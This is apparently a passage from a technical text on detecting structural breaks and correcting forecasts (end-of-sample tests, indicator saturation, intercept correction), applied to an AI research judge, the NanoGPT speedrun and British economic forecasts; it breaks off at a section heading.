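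Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result at a chosen date may reflect a change at some other date. A laboratory that tested its judge for a break at the launch of a famous new model could easily blame the launch for an earlier change.

If nobody knows the date, the analyst can compute the statistic for every possible date and take the largest, as Richard Quandt suggested, also in 1960. The largest of many statistics will often be high by chance, so it needs a stricter limit. Andrews (1993) worked out the theory in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*. For a single coefficient, the 1% limit is about 12.2, compared with 6.6 when the date is known.

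Even the stricter limits can be too lenient. Hansen tested a seven-coefficient model of American output growth from 1960 to 2011 and got a statistic of 27. Under the standard theory, a statistic that large has a 0.8% probability if there was no break. When he simulated many series without a break, using the same explanatory variables and similar noise, the probability was 10.6%. The same check left no doubt about a fall in the variance of growth around 1983, the start of the Great Moderation. Boldea and Hall recommend always using such simulations to set the limits.

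### Why the search leaves out the latest dates

When analysts search for a break, they usually leave out the first and last 15% of the dates. In a series of 200 months, they don't look for a break that began in the last 30, though they still use the data from those months.

One reason is that a separate fit to a few observations is unreliable. *A new class of change point test statistics of Rényi type* (Horváth, Miller and Rice, 2019) describes a second, mathematical reason. If the search covers every date, the largest standardized statistic grows without limit as the series gets longer, even if there was no break, so no fixed threshold can control false alarms.

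Leaving out 15% is a convention, but Hidalgo and Seo (2013), in *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample*, found much lower power with 15% than with 5%. They preferred their own whole-sample test for late breaks. Casini and Perron caution that whole-sample tests usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size.

### Andrews's end-of-sample test

In 2003 Andrews published a test for cases with only a few observations after the suspected break. Chow's test can be used on so few observations, but its limits are then valid only if the noise is normally distributed. Andrews derived the limits from the history of the series instead. For a model that is just an average, the test works as follows.

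1. Choose $m$, the number of latest observations to test, and let $n$ be the number before them.
2. Estimate the average from all $n+m$ observations, and find the errors $\hat e$ of the last $m$.
3. Compute $S = (\sum \hat e)^2/m$, which is large if the errors mostly have the same sign.
4. Slide a window of length $m$ through the earlier data, which gives $n-m+1$ overlapping blocks. Compute the same statistic for each block, estimating the average each time without roughly the first half of that block.
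5. The p-value is the share of earlier blocks whose statistic is at least as large as $S$. A share below 5% is evidence of a break.

Suppose a judge has 63 months of results, and its accuracy in the last three was 8, 6 and 10 points below average. Then $S = 24^2/3 = 192$. The first 60 months contain 58 three-month blocks. If two of them have a statistic of 192 or more, the p-value is $2/58 = 3.4\%$.

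The comparison doesn't assume normal noise, and if bad months tend to come in runs, the earlier blocks contain such runs too. But it assumes the earlier record is typical. A calm history makes ordinary variation look like a break, while an old crisis leaves large statistics in the record that can hide a new one. If the history is short, with fewer than 20 blocks, a single bad one is enough to keep the p-value above 5%.

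Hansen applied the test to forecasts of American output growth, using the last three years of data up to 2011. He ran two versions for each of eight forecast horizons, and only one of the 16 p-values was below 5%, about what chance would produce. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) adapts the method to series that normally move together, and *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series* (Astill, Harvey and colleagues, 2016) uses it to look for price bubbles that are still growing.

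### Power by number of observations and size of break

McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, simulated series of 200 observations in which the intercept rose late in the sample by one standard deviation of the noise. He ran Chow's test at the 5% level, both at the true break date and at the 15% mark. The last two columns of the table come from the standard error formula, not his simulations, and cover shifts half and twice as large, tested at the true date.

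| Observations after the break | Power at the true date | Power at the 15% mark | Half the shift | Twice the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7% | 8% | 51% |
| 3 | 40% | 11% | 14% | 93% |
| 6 | 68% | 21% | 23% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 86% | 42% | 34% | Over 99% |
| 17 | 97% | 83% | 50% | Over 99% |

With ten observations after the break, testing at the 15% mark instead of the true date halves the power, because 20 of the 30 observations after that mark come from before the break. Having more observations before the break hardly helps. In series of 3,200 observations with eight after the break, the power at the true date was 81%, slightly less than with ten after the break in a series of 200.

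Chow's test kept its false-alarm rate between about 5% and 8% throughout. McCracken also tried a test of whether recent forecast errors average zero. This test gave false alarms in 9% of series with ten errors and 30% with two, because it estimates the noise from the recent errors alone, and two errors can easily be close together by chance. A laboratory with few new results should estimate the noise from its judge's longer record.

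With normal noise, Chow's test at the true date is about as powerful as any test that allows for shifts in both directions can be, so Andrews's end-of-sample test is unlikely to beat these figures. Andrews's test does have a more reliable false-alarm rate when the noise isn't normal. McCracken notes that its power doesn't approach 100% as the history grows, because the number of recent observations stays fixed, but he describes its power in simulations as reasonable.

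Horváth and colleagues compared several tests on real data, the daily returns of American bank shares around the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers on September 15, 2008. Their own test compares the average error before and after each date, and leaves out only about six days at each end of a 900-day series, compared with 135 under the 15% rule. It detected a break with half a month of data after the bankruptcy, about half a month sooner than two older tests. Andrews's end-of-sample test detected nothing by the end of October, even though the researchers gave it the date of the bankruptcy. Horváth and colleagues chose this single episode and also invented the test that did best, so the result is weak evidence about which test is better in general.

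Researchers also disagree about what kind of change to look for. Busetti found in *On detecting end-of-sample instabilities* that tests designed for gradually drifting coefficients generally did better than tests for a single shift when the date of a late break was unknown. Casini and Perron distrust tests that don't model breaks explicitly, because such tests can lose power as the break gets larger. A large unmodeled break can inflate the estimate of the noise, which makes the break look less unusual.

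### How long a laboratory would wait

Suppose a research judge has been right on 80% of pairs and a break lowers this to 70%. The number of results needed to detect the fall with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the old accuracy and $p_1$ the new one. With 0.8 and 0.7, $n$ is about 109. The table gives approximate numbers for other falls and false-alarm rates.

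| Accuracy after the break | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 197 | 418 | 671 |
| 70% | 52 | 109 | 173 |
| 60% | 14 | 29 | 45 |
| 50% | 6 | 13 | 20 |

All 109 judgments must be made after the break, which takes eleven months at ten a month. If success is measured by citations after two years, the last outcome arrives 35 months after the break. By then the judge will have made about 350 judgments since the break, and about 240 of them will still have no outcome.

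Making more judgments shortens only part of the wait. At 100 a month, the laboratory would have enough judgments within two months of the break, but it would still wait two years for the citations.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the laboratory knows the old accuracy exactly, that the results are independent, and that it tests once, on precisely the judgments made since the break. If half of the 109 judgments came from before the break, the power would drop from 80% to about 38%. Testing every month would take more results because it would require the stricter limits for continual monitoring.

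#### Faster outcomes

A laboratory could use an early proxy for success, such as citations after six months. Suppose the proxy picks the same winner as the final outcome in a share $q$ of pairs, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. A judge with true accuracy $a$ then appears to have an accuracy of

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

so a real fall in accuracy shrinks by a factor of $2q-1$. If $q$ is 90%, a fall from 80% to 70% looks like a fall from 74% to 66%. The agreement rates below are invented.

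| Outcome | Agreement with two-year citations | Label delay | Results needed | Total wait at ten a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year citations | 100% | 24 months | 109 | 35 months |
| Six-month citations | 90% | 6 months | 196 | 26 months |
| Reviewers' opinions | 80% | 1 month | 384 | 40 months |

Here the fastest outcome gives the slowest warning, because it needs more than three times as many results.

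A proxy can also go wrong at the same time as the judge. If the proxy's agreement with final outcomes fell from 90% to 80% while the judge stayed equally accurate, the judge's apparent accuracy would fall from 74% to 68%, which looks like a break in the judge. Missing a real break is worse, because early citations can hide a shift towards slower research, and checking them against final outcomes takes the full two years.

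#### A break that affects few pairs

A relative shift may affect only the pairs that compare two particular directions. Suppose these are a fifth of all pairs, and the judge's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 70%. Its overall accuracy falls by only two points, to 78%, and detecting that would take about 2,530 results, or 21 years at ten a month. Scoring the affected pairs separately reduces the number needed to 109, but only two arrive each month, so detection still takes four and a half years, plus any label delay.

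A reversal is much easier to detect. If accuracy on the affected pairs falls from 80% to 30%, seven of those pairs, which take four months to collect, are enough to detect the change. Flagging a break when three or fewer of the seven are right gives a false-alarm rate of 3% and a power of 87%.

Separate scoring works best when the laboratory knows which directions to compare. Ten directions make 45 possible comparisons, and keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% means testing each at about 0.1%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in any one comparison would then take about 260 results from it, instead of 109.

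### Acting before the test is significant

Allowing more false alarms shortens the wait to detect a break. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about half as many results at a 20% false-alarm rate as at a 5% rate. The conventional 5% does not reflect how harmful a false alarm or a missed fall would be, so a laboratory has no particular reason to adopt it.

Suppose that correcting the judge, perhaps by spreading tests more evenly over research directions, costs $C$ if there was no break and gains $B$ if there was one. Correcting it is worthwhile on average if the probability of a break is greater than

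$$\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a needless correction loses one successful project and a missed break loses four that the correction would have saved, the laboratory should act when the probability of a break is above 20%, even if a break is probably not the explanation.

To estimate the probability of a break, the laboratory needs a prior estimate as well as results. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a break has lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%, and 20 of the latest 30 verdicts were right. The p-value is 6%, just short of significance. But this record is four times as likely if accuracy is 70% as if it is 80%, so the odds of a break rise from 1 to 9 to about 4 to 9. That is a probability of 31%, well above the threshold.

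The conclusion depends on figures that nobody knows well. With a prior of 5%, the probability of a break would be only 17%, and the laboratory should not correct the judge. If the correction would save only two of the four projects, the threshold would rise to 33%, above the original 31% probability of a break.

A correction that is easy to reverse is safer to make on weak evidence. Suppose the laboratory makes the correction when the probability of a break is 31%, then waits for 30 more results. If the judge is right on 20 of those too, the probability rises to 64%. If the judge is right on 24, it falls to 17%, and the laboratory can go back to following the judge.

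## Indicator saturation: telling a one-off breakthrough from a regime change

The first sign of a break may be a single surprising success. Suppose projects in research direction A yield 5 on average and those in direction B yield 4, with a standard deviation of 1, and then one B project yields 7. The laboratory should stay with A if this was a one-off breakthrough, because B's average is still 4, but it should switch to B if this is the first result of a new regime in which B averages 7.

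A one-off gain of 3 and a lasting rise of 3 fit the result equally well, so the laboratory can rely only on its prior estimate. If one in five such surprises in the past began a lasting change, B's expected payoff is $0.2 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 4 = 4.6$, which is still below A's.

One more B project would help a great deal. If it yields 6.5, the probability of a new regime rises from 20% to 83%, and if it yields 4.5, the probability falls to about 1%. This calculation assumes that the new average would be exactly 7. The first project's result probably overstates the new average, since the laboratory noticed that project only because it did so well.

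Economists have the same difficulty with the newest figure in a series. Castle and colleagues point out in their 2016 overview that a break with only one data point looks exactly like a measurement error, but the two require opposite corrections. Suppose the café's owner expects takings of 10, the till shows 6, and the model's next forecast is 8. If the till was wrong and the true figure was 10, the forecast should rise to 10. If takings have shifted for good and the model will be 4 too high again, the forecast should fall to 4.

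### Impulse-indicator saturation

In 2008 Hendry, Johansen and Santos published a way to search a series for outliers without knowing how many there are or when they occur. The method uses impulse indicators, variables that each equal 1 at a single date and 0 at all others. An indicator's coefficient measures how far that date's observation is from the average, and including the indicator stops the observation from influencing the average.

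Impulse-indicator saturation creates one indicator for every observation. A series of 100 observations therefore has 100 indicators as well as an average to estimate, which is more than the data allow in one go. The simplest solution enters them in two blocks:

1. Fit the average together with the indicators for the first 50 dates. The last 50 observations now determine the average. Note which indicators are significant.
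2. Remove those indicators and do the same with the last 50 dates.
3. Fit the average with all the indicators noted so far, and keep those that are still significant.

Even if the series has no outliers, each indicator has a small chance of looking significant. With $T$ indicators and a significance level of $\alpha$, the expected number of falsely significant indicators is $\alpha T$. For 100 observations at the 1% level, that is one indicator, and keeping it uses up about one observation's worth of data.

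### Step-indicator saturation

A location shift would need an impulse indicator for every date after it. *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* (Castle, Doornik and colleagues, 2015) replaced the impulses with steps. A step indicator equals 0 before a given date and 1 from then on, so one can represent a lasting shift, and two can represent a temporary shift by marking its start and end.

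The procedure uses the same blocks, but the steps overlap. When a block contains a step for every date, each coefficient is the difference between two neighbouring observations, even if the shift lasted for years. At the 1% level, a shift must then be about 3.8 standard deviations to have a 50% chance of being detected. The remedy is to delete the least significant step, refit, and repeat. After each deletion, the remaining coefficients are estimated from more observations. A program called Autometrics also tries many blocks and orders of deletion.

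Castle, Doornik and colleagues tested these versions on 1,000 artificial series of 100 observations each. The table shows how often each version, at the 1% level, kept the step at exactly the right date when the shift lasted ten observations.

| Method | Shift of 2 standard deviations | Shift of 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, date known in advance | 99% | 100% |
| Two blocks, no gradual deletion | 13% | 63% |
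| Two blocks, deleting one step at a time | 57% | 93% |
| Autometrics | 57% | 95% |

Most of the apparent misses for the smaller shift were steps detected at the wrong date. Autometrics found a step within three observations of the true date in about 92% of the series. A laboratory can therefore be more confident that a shift took place than that it happened in the exact month estimated.

### The latest observation

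Step saturation requires no minimum length for a regime, so unlike tests that leave out the latest 15% of dates, it can look for a shift at the very end of a series. But at the last observation, it can't distinguish a lasting shift from a one-off change. In a series of five observations, the impulse for the fifth date and the step that starts there are both 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, so no test can tell them apart. A sixth observation adds a 0 to the impulse and a 1 to the step, and the data can then begin to provide evidence for one over the other.

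With a long earlier record and a known date, the probability of keeping a step of two standard deviations after $n$ observations is

$$\Phi(2\sqrt{n} - c)$$

where $c$ is the critical value, 2.58 at the 1% level. The table combines this with the false indicators that Castle, Doornik and colleagues found in series without a shift.

| Significance level | False steps per 100 | Kept after 1 observation | After 2 | After 4 |
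|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 | 52% | 81% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 28% | 60% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 10% | 32% | 76% |

At the 1% level, the analyst will therefore probably miss such a regime at its first observation but will probably catch it by the second. The chances of detection are lower if the analyst also has to search for the date the regime began.

### British growth since the 1950s

Castle and colleagues applied step saturation at the 0.5% level to the annual growth of British output, measured quarterly from the mid-1950s to 2011. They matched the steps to episodes in British economic history, and the dates below are those of the episodes.

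| Episode | Date |
|---|---|
| Macmillan's stimulus before an election | 1959 |
| Wilson's expansion | Mid-1960s |
| Devaluation of the pound | 1967 |
| Barber boom | 1972–73 |
| Oil crisis | From late 1973 |
| Thatcher recession | 1980–81 |
| Lawson boom | Late 1980s |
| Crash after the boom | Early 1990s |
| Exit from the European exchange rate mechanism, then growth | From late 1992 |
| Great Recession | From 2008 |

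With about 220 observations, the expected number of false steps is only about one, so most of these shifts are probably more than noise. But that figure assumes the noise is independent across observations. Annual growth rates in successive quarters overlap, so one exceptional quarter raises four observations in a row and can look like a short regime. The matching episodes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because post-war Britain changed policy so often that almost any date is close to a change.

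Finding past shifts did not reliably improve forecasts. Castle and colleagues fitted models to data up to 2007, with and without impulse and step indicators, and forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from 2008 to mid-2011. The indicators cut the typical error of a model based on past growth alone from 1.6 to 1.4 percentage points. In a model that also used inflation and interest rates, they raised the error from 2.0 to 2.6 points. For unemployment between 2009 and 2014, the indicators improved the forecasts of both models tested, though they could not represent shifts that had yet to happen.

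### Overfitting, thresholds and gradual change

Indicator saturation starts with more variables than observations, but it limits overfitting by removing nearly all of them, and the expected number of false ones kept is known in advance. The simulations support this for series without shifts, and Castle, Doornik and colleagues cite separate simulations by Bergamelli and Urga with similar results. The lasso and least angle regression, common alternatives in machine learning, add variables one after another instead of deleting them. In series with two temporary shifts, least angle regression detected the shifts more often than step saturation, but it also kept about 16% of the irrelevant steps, compared with 2–4% for Autometrics.

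The reply is weaker for real data. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, impulse saturation will label too many ordinary results as outliers. Research payoffs may well follow this pattern, since a few projects often account for much of the gain.

The result depends on the significance level. As with other break tests, the analyst can set the level according to how serious each kind of mistake would be. Setting $\alpha = 1/T$ gives about one false indicator on average. A laboratory should choose the level before it sees the results, because otherwise it can make a regime appear or disappear at will.

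Gradual change is harder to handle. Even a sudden shift often looks smooth in the data, because people and institutions take time to adjust. Step saturation approximates a slope with a series of steps, and the dates of those steps mean little. Analysts who know what shape to expect can use an indicator with that shape instead of a step. For instance, researchers studying tree rings designed an indicator shaped like the Greek letter ν to detect the cooling after volcanic eruptions.

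Without such knowledge, a curve and a few steps can fit equally well. When Castle, Doornik and colleagues simulated a curved relation with no shifts, adding steps to the variables the program could select lowered its chance of keeping the squared term from 68% to 56%.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Few research fields have a record long enough for these methods, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, does. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires contestants to use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed body of text. Training took 45 minutes in May 2024.

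In early 2026, a commenter on the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reported testing the record times for a break. The test, Quandt's search over all dates, put the most significant break at record 12, in November 2024. According to the commenter's summary, which the AI model Gemini wrote, progress then slowed. On a chart with logarithmic scales for both time and record number, the slope went from −0.80 to −0.53, so doubling the number of records cut the time by 43% before the break and by 31% after it.

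Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. The record times are poor evidence of whether this was a one-off breakthrough or the start of a new regime, because each one builds on all the gains before it. Even a one-off breakthrough lowers every later time, so it looks like a step. It looks like an impulse in the series of gains, the percentage by which each record cuts the time.

| Records | Dates | Average cut per record |
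|---|---|---|
| 2–12 | June–November 2024 | 18% |
| 13–21 | November 2024–January 2025 | 6% |
| 22–78 | To March 2026 | 1.3% |

Record 12's cut of 30% was normal for its time, as records 2 and 5 had cut 30% and 32%. Measured in logarithms, it was about one and a half standard deviations above the average of the ten gains before it, but about eleven above the average of the nine after it, so it counts as an outlier only when compared with the later regime. It was the last of the large early gains and therefore marks the end of a fast period.

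Even that break may depend on the scale used. A smooth power law drawn through records 1 and 12 has a slope of −0.88 and predicts average cuts of about 5% for the next nine records and 2% for the 57 after those. The first prediction is close to what happened, so the slowdown after record 12 can be explained without a break. The second is too high. Starting from record 21's three minutes, the curve would have reached 57 seconds by record 78, but the actual time was 86 seconds. The evidence for a slowdown beyond the smooth curve therefore comes mostly from later records, not from the date the test picked.

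#### What the speedrun record can support

The series shows clearly that gains per record became smaller, but it is much less reliable evidence of when that happened or which research was worth doing. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21, which added about 2% to the time of the same program, more than the average later gain. Contestants also decide how many ideas to combine in one record. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, warns that some gains come from tuning to the benchmark and that the contest can't show which ideas work at larger scales.

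Counting by record also hides how much time passed between records. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months. One commenter admitted they had thought progress had reached its limit. Anyone who treated the flat months as a new regime would have given up too early.

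The best evidence of a real change comes from data other than the record times. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the source of each idea. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an original idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The early contestants were mostly applying techniques that others had developed, and record 12 was largely a switch to a newly released software library. A July study by METR (2026) put the change of pace at around record 19 and estimated that a 1% gain cost about $200 of contestants' labour before it and $2,500 after it. These figures are rough, based on two interviews and a language model's guesses about working hours.

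This may only look like a relative shift from borrowing ideas to inventing them. METR also estimated that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a borrowed one, so borrowing was still the better choice when there was something left to borrow. A research judge trained on the early records would have been right to prefer known techniques, but would have overestimated how many were left. The record isn't enough to settle this either, because it omits failed attempts, and the contestants METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on those.

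#### An 83% gain in October 2026

On October 28, 2026, Brunborg reported in *N-gram hinted language modeling* that giving the model retrieved hints based on short runs of text had cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a gain of 83%. None of the gains METR studied between early 2025 and April 2026 exceeded 8%. An indicator for this record would be significant at any level in use, but the record was the last observation when it was announced, so its impulse indicator and its step indicator were the same variable.

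If this was a one-off and gains go back to 1.3%, the next record will be about 6.6 seconds, but if gains return to the 18% of 2024, it will be about 5.5 seconds.

There is some evidence for each reading. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* estimated that a gain ten times as large as recent ones should occur about once in fifty records, so a contest with more than 80 records should have had one or two without any change of regime. But the time had already halved between March and October 2026, when halving it had previously taken about fourteen months, so progress may have sped up before Brunborg's record.

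The next record alone may not be enough to tell a one-off breakthrough from a regime change. Contestants will probably start by tuning the new method, which could produce a few large gains even if the breakthrough was a one-off. Large gains from unrelated ideas would be better evidence of a regime change.

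## Forecasting trials: intercept correction and differencing

A forecaster who can't tell a one-off surprise from a lasting shift still has to make the next forecast. Economists commonly use intercept correction or differencing for this. Both use the latest outcomes to move forecasts towards the new level, without requiring an explanation of what changed.

### How the devices work

Intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In the first week after the office closed, the café's owner forecast takings of 10 but took only 8, an error of −2. The model's forecast for the second week is 9, and the correction lowers it to 7. Professional forecasters have long made such adjustments, though Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, recall that critics called them a "con factor" or "cheat term".

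Differencing forecasts the next change instead of the next level. For the café, this gives

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t + r(y_t - y_{t-1})$$

The long-run average $m$ has dropped out, so the forecast can't depend on an outdated value of it. After takings of 10 and then 8, the forecast is $8 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 7$, the same as with intercept correction. The two devices always give the same forecast for this model. A cruder version of differencing also drops $r$ and forecasts no change, which here means 8.

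### When a correction pays

Let $b$ be the bias that the shift causes, which is $(1-r)d$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows that the error of a corrected forecast is the change in the uncorrected error:

$$(b + e_{t+1}) - (b + e_t) = e_{t+1} - e_t$$

The bias cancels, but the error now contains the noise of two weeks. The mean squared error therefore goes from $b^2 + \sigma^2$ to $2\sigma^2$, which for the café is a fall from 5 to 2. If there was no shift, it rises from 1 to 2. The break-even point is where

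$$b^2 = \sigma^2$$

For the café this is a bias of 1, or a shift of £2,000 a week in average takings. After a smaller shift, the correction makes the forecasts worse overall.

Neither intercept correction nor differencing helps with the first forecast after the break, because the latest observed error predates the break. Intercept correction adds old noise to an already biased forecast, so the mean squared error is $b^2 + 2\sigma^2 = 6$, compared with 5 for the uncorrected model.

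The owner could also add the average of the last four errors, which is less noisy but takes four weeks to adjust fully. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Method | Before the closure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Add the latest error | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add the average of the last four errors | 1.25 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
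| Forecast no change | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2.33 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.33 |

Correcting the forecast every week increases error in calm weeks but reduces it after a break. If the owner would otherwise take ten weeks to notice the shift and refit the model, adding the latest error to each forecast reduces squared error by 26 units over those weeks. It increases squared error by 1 unit in every calm week, so it reduces error overall only if there are fewer than 26 calm weeks per break. Adding the average of the last four errors saves 30 units after a break and increases squared error by a quarter of a unit per calm week, so the limit rises to 120 calm weeks per break.

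Intercept correction also causes a second bad forecast after a one-off event. If a burst pipe closes the café for part of a week and the forecast misses by −4, the correction lowers the next forecast by 4, and that forecast then misses by +4.

### British growth and unemployment after 2007

In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015) worked out the biases and variances of such devices after location shifts, one-off impulses and measurement errors. They found that the devices reduce the typical error when a shift is large relative to the noise, as the break-even formula implies.

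The same economists tested the devices in the indicator saturation trial, which used forecasts of annual British growth from 2008 to mid-2011. A negative average error means the forecasts were too high.

| Method | Average error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model of past growth | −1.1 | 1.6 |
| Same model, adding the latest error | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Model with inflation and interest rates | −1.2 | 2.0 |
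| Same model, differenced | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| No change in growth | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Smoothed differencing, two quarters | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Smoothed differencing, four quarters | −0.1 | 1.8 |

All the robust devices nearly eliminated the bias, but they didn't all improve the forecasts. The no-change rule almost exactly broke even, because its extra noise cancelled the benefit of removing the bias. Averaging over four quarters was worse than leaving the simpler model alone, because growth was changing too fast for a year-old figure to be useful.

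The best results came from keeping a fitted model's coefficients and correcting or differencing its forecasts, an approach that Hendry set out in 2006. The model with inflation and interest rates had some of the worst forecasts in the trial, but its differenced version, with the same coefficients, had some of the best. So the model still contained useful information about how growth moves from quarter to quarter, but its outdated average made the original forecasts poor. The trial has only 14 forecasts, all from one recession, and it used figures as they stood in 2011, which forecasters in 2008 did not have.

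British unemployment, by contrast, had no clear location shift between 2009 and 2014, and the devices did not improve the forecasts. In 2010 the corrected forecasts were worse than the originals. The economists also looked at 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift, and found that robust devices produced better forecasts in those periods.

### A trial that did not start from a known break

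Most trials of these devices concentrate on periods when the researchers knew something had changed, which favours the devices. Hendry and Clements report one that covered both stable and unstable periods. It used a model of output growth and the gap between one-year and three-month interest rates, fitted to data from 1959 onwards. Starting at the end of 1969, the model forecast one to eight quarters ahead in each of 118 successive quarters.

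One strategy carried recent errors forward into every forecast. A second treated the recent quarters as one-offs, leaving them out when estimating the coefficients and adding nothing to the forecasts. Either could be automatic or depend on a test for a break. The last strategy made no corrections.

In forecasts of the interest-rate gap, always carrying the errors forward did much worse than never correcting. Treating recent errors as one-offs did better than never correcting, and testing first did slightly better than correcting automatically. The results for output growth were similar.

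Hendry and Clements attribute the result to the history of the errors. Before 1982 there were many outliers, and carrying an outlier forward produces a second bad forecast. After 1982, which covers most of the trial, there were no breaks, so the correction only added noise. The trial is reasonable evidence against permanent correction, but it covers one small model, and the correction would have done better in a history with more lasting shifts.

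The devices can also be less accurate than a large model at longer horizons. In a study of Norway's central bank that Hendry and Clements describe, simple methods were more accurate than the bank's large model up to four quarters ahead, but less accurate at twelve. The simple methods were less biased, but their noise grew with the horizon until it outweighed this advantage.

### Productivity forecasts that kept returning to the old trend

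The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts British productivity up to five years ahead, and the government's tax and spending plans depend on these forecasts. After the financial crisis, the OBR kept predicting that productivity would return to its old trend. Castle, Hendry and Martinez explain in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (2026) that the OBR's model is a large system of linked equations, so a single shift can change many of them at once. Working out which equations have changed and by how much can take years.

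The smooth random walk is a newer robust device that avoids this work. It estimates the current growth rate from the previous two years, so one odd quarter has little influence. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) compares its forecasts with those the OBR published, using the figures available at each date.

| Period of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|
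| 2010 to early 2020 | Smoothed forecasts much better beyond about 5 quarters ahead |
| 2010 to 2025 | Similar up to about 10 quarters ahead, then smoothed forecasts increasingly better |
| 2022 to 2025, new measure of productivity | A similar pattern |

An outdated trend causes larger errors at longer horizons. If the OBR expects growth of 2% a year and the true rate is 0.5%, its forecast is less than 0.4% too high after one quarter but 7.7% too high after five years. The smoothed method's errors also grow with the horizon, but if its two-year average is half a point too high, its five-year forecast is only about 2.5% too high.

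Including the pandemic doubled the horizon at which the smoothed method began to outperform the OBR's forecasts. The lockdowns caused spikes in measured productivity that soon reversed, and a method that follows the last two years will have projected some of that movement forward. Castle and colleagues invented the method they were testing, and the record from 2010 to 2025 contains only three separate five-year periods. But the OBR's errors had the same sign for so long that almost any method based on recent growth would probably have done better at long horizons.

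The OBR's staff already adjusted the model's forecasts by judgment, so the ability to correct forecasts isn't enough unless someone uses it to override the model's central assumption, which here was that the old trend would return.

### When the trend itself breaks

Intercept correction works poorly if a series keeps moving away from the forecasts. If a model always forecasts 2% inflation while actual inflation rises from 3% to 4%, 5% and 6%, its errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Adding the latest error to each new forecast gives 3%, 4% and 5% for the last three periods, each a point too low.

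Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, propose fitting a new trend as soon as such a run of errors appears. In the example, once the pattern is clear, extending the trend in the errors gives the right forecast each time. In *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation* (2025), they argue that quickly replacing intercept corrections with such trends would have produced accurate forecasts of British inflation as it rose to its peak of 11% in 2022.

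They made this argument after the event, and a fitted trend overshoots when inflation stops rising. If inflation in the example stays at 6%, intercept correction correctly forecasts 6%, while the trend forecasts 7%.

### Forecasts during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic tested fast-adapting methods in real time. From mid-March 2020, Castle, Doornik and Hendry forecast confirmed cases and deaths roughly four times a week for about 50 countries, 50 American states and later more than 300 English local authorities. Their method separated the trend from the weekly reporting pattern, allowed the trend to break at any date, and projected it by averaging simple models that dampen growth.

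They compared the results with forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which used models of how epidemics grow. Their method forecast deaths very well, particularly early in the pandemic, when little was known about the disease. Its forecasts of cases were about average. In 2021 it failed to predict the slowdown in deaths that vaccination brought, because they had not adjusted it for vaccines. Although everyone knew that vaccination was under way, the method could adjust only after its forecasts had been wrong.

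This supports adaptable methods in general more than differencing alone. A narrower test used daily carbon dioxide emissions in 2020, which fell sharply when countries locked down. The economists compared an ordinary one-lag model, a differenced version of it and their averaging method. The differenced version was the most accurate one day ahead, but by seven days ahead the averaging method was mostly better.

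Differencing forecast poorly when there were few data to estimate the coefficients. The first forecast used only eight observations, and in early February both the ordinary and the differenced models for global emissions made large errors. When the economists halved the change that the differenced model projected, its typical error often fell by nearly half, which suggests that the full change contained a lot of noise.

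### Correcting a judge that assigns grades

For a research judge that assigns grades, the equivalent of intercept correction is adjusting how often it gives each grade. The management judge with the outdated quality bar gave a share of top grades that was about 12.5 percentage points too high. A laboratory could make the judge stricter until its share of top grades matched the share in recent outcomes.

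The laboratory has to estimate that share, and the break-even rule applies to the estimate. If the true share is 25%, an estimate from $n$ recent articles has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

With 120 articles this is 4 points, far less than the excess, so the correction is well worth making. With 12 articles it is 12.5 points, and the correction adds as much error as it removes. The recent articles must also resemble the ones the judge will evaluate next. A test set with equal numbers from every tier, like the one in that study, can't be used to estimate how common top-tier work is.

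### Correcting a judge that ranks

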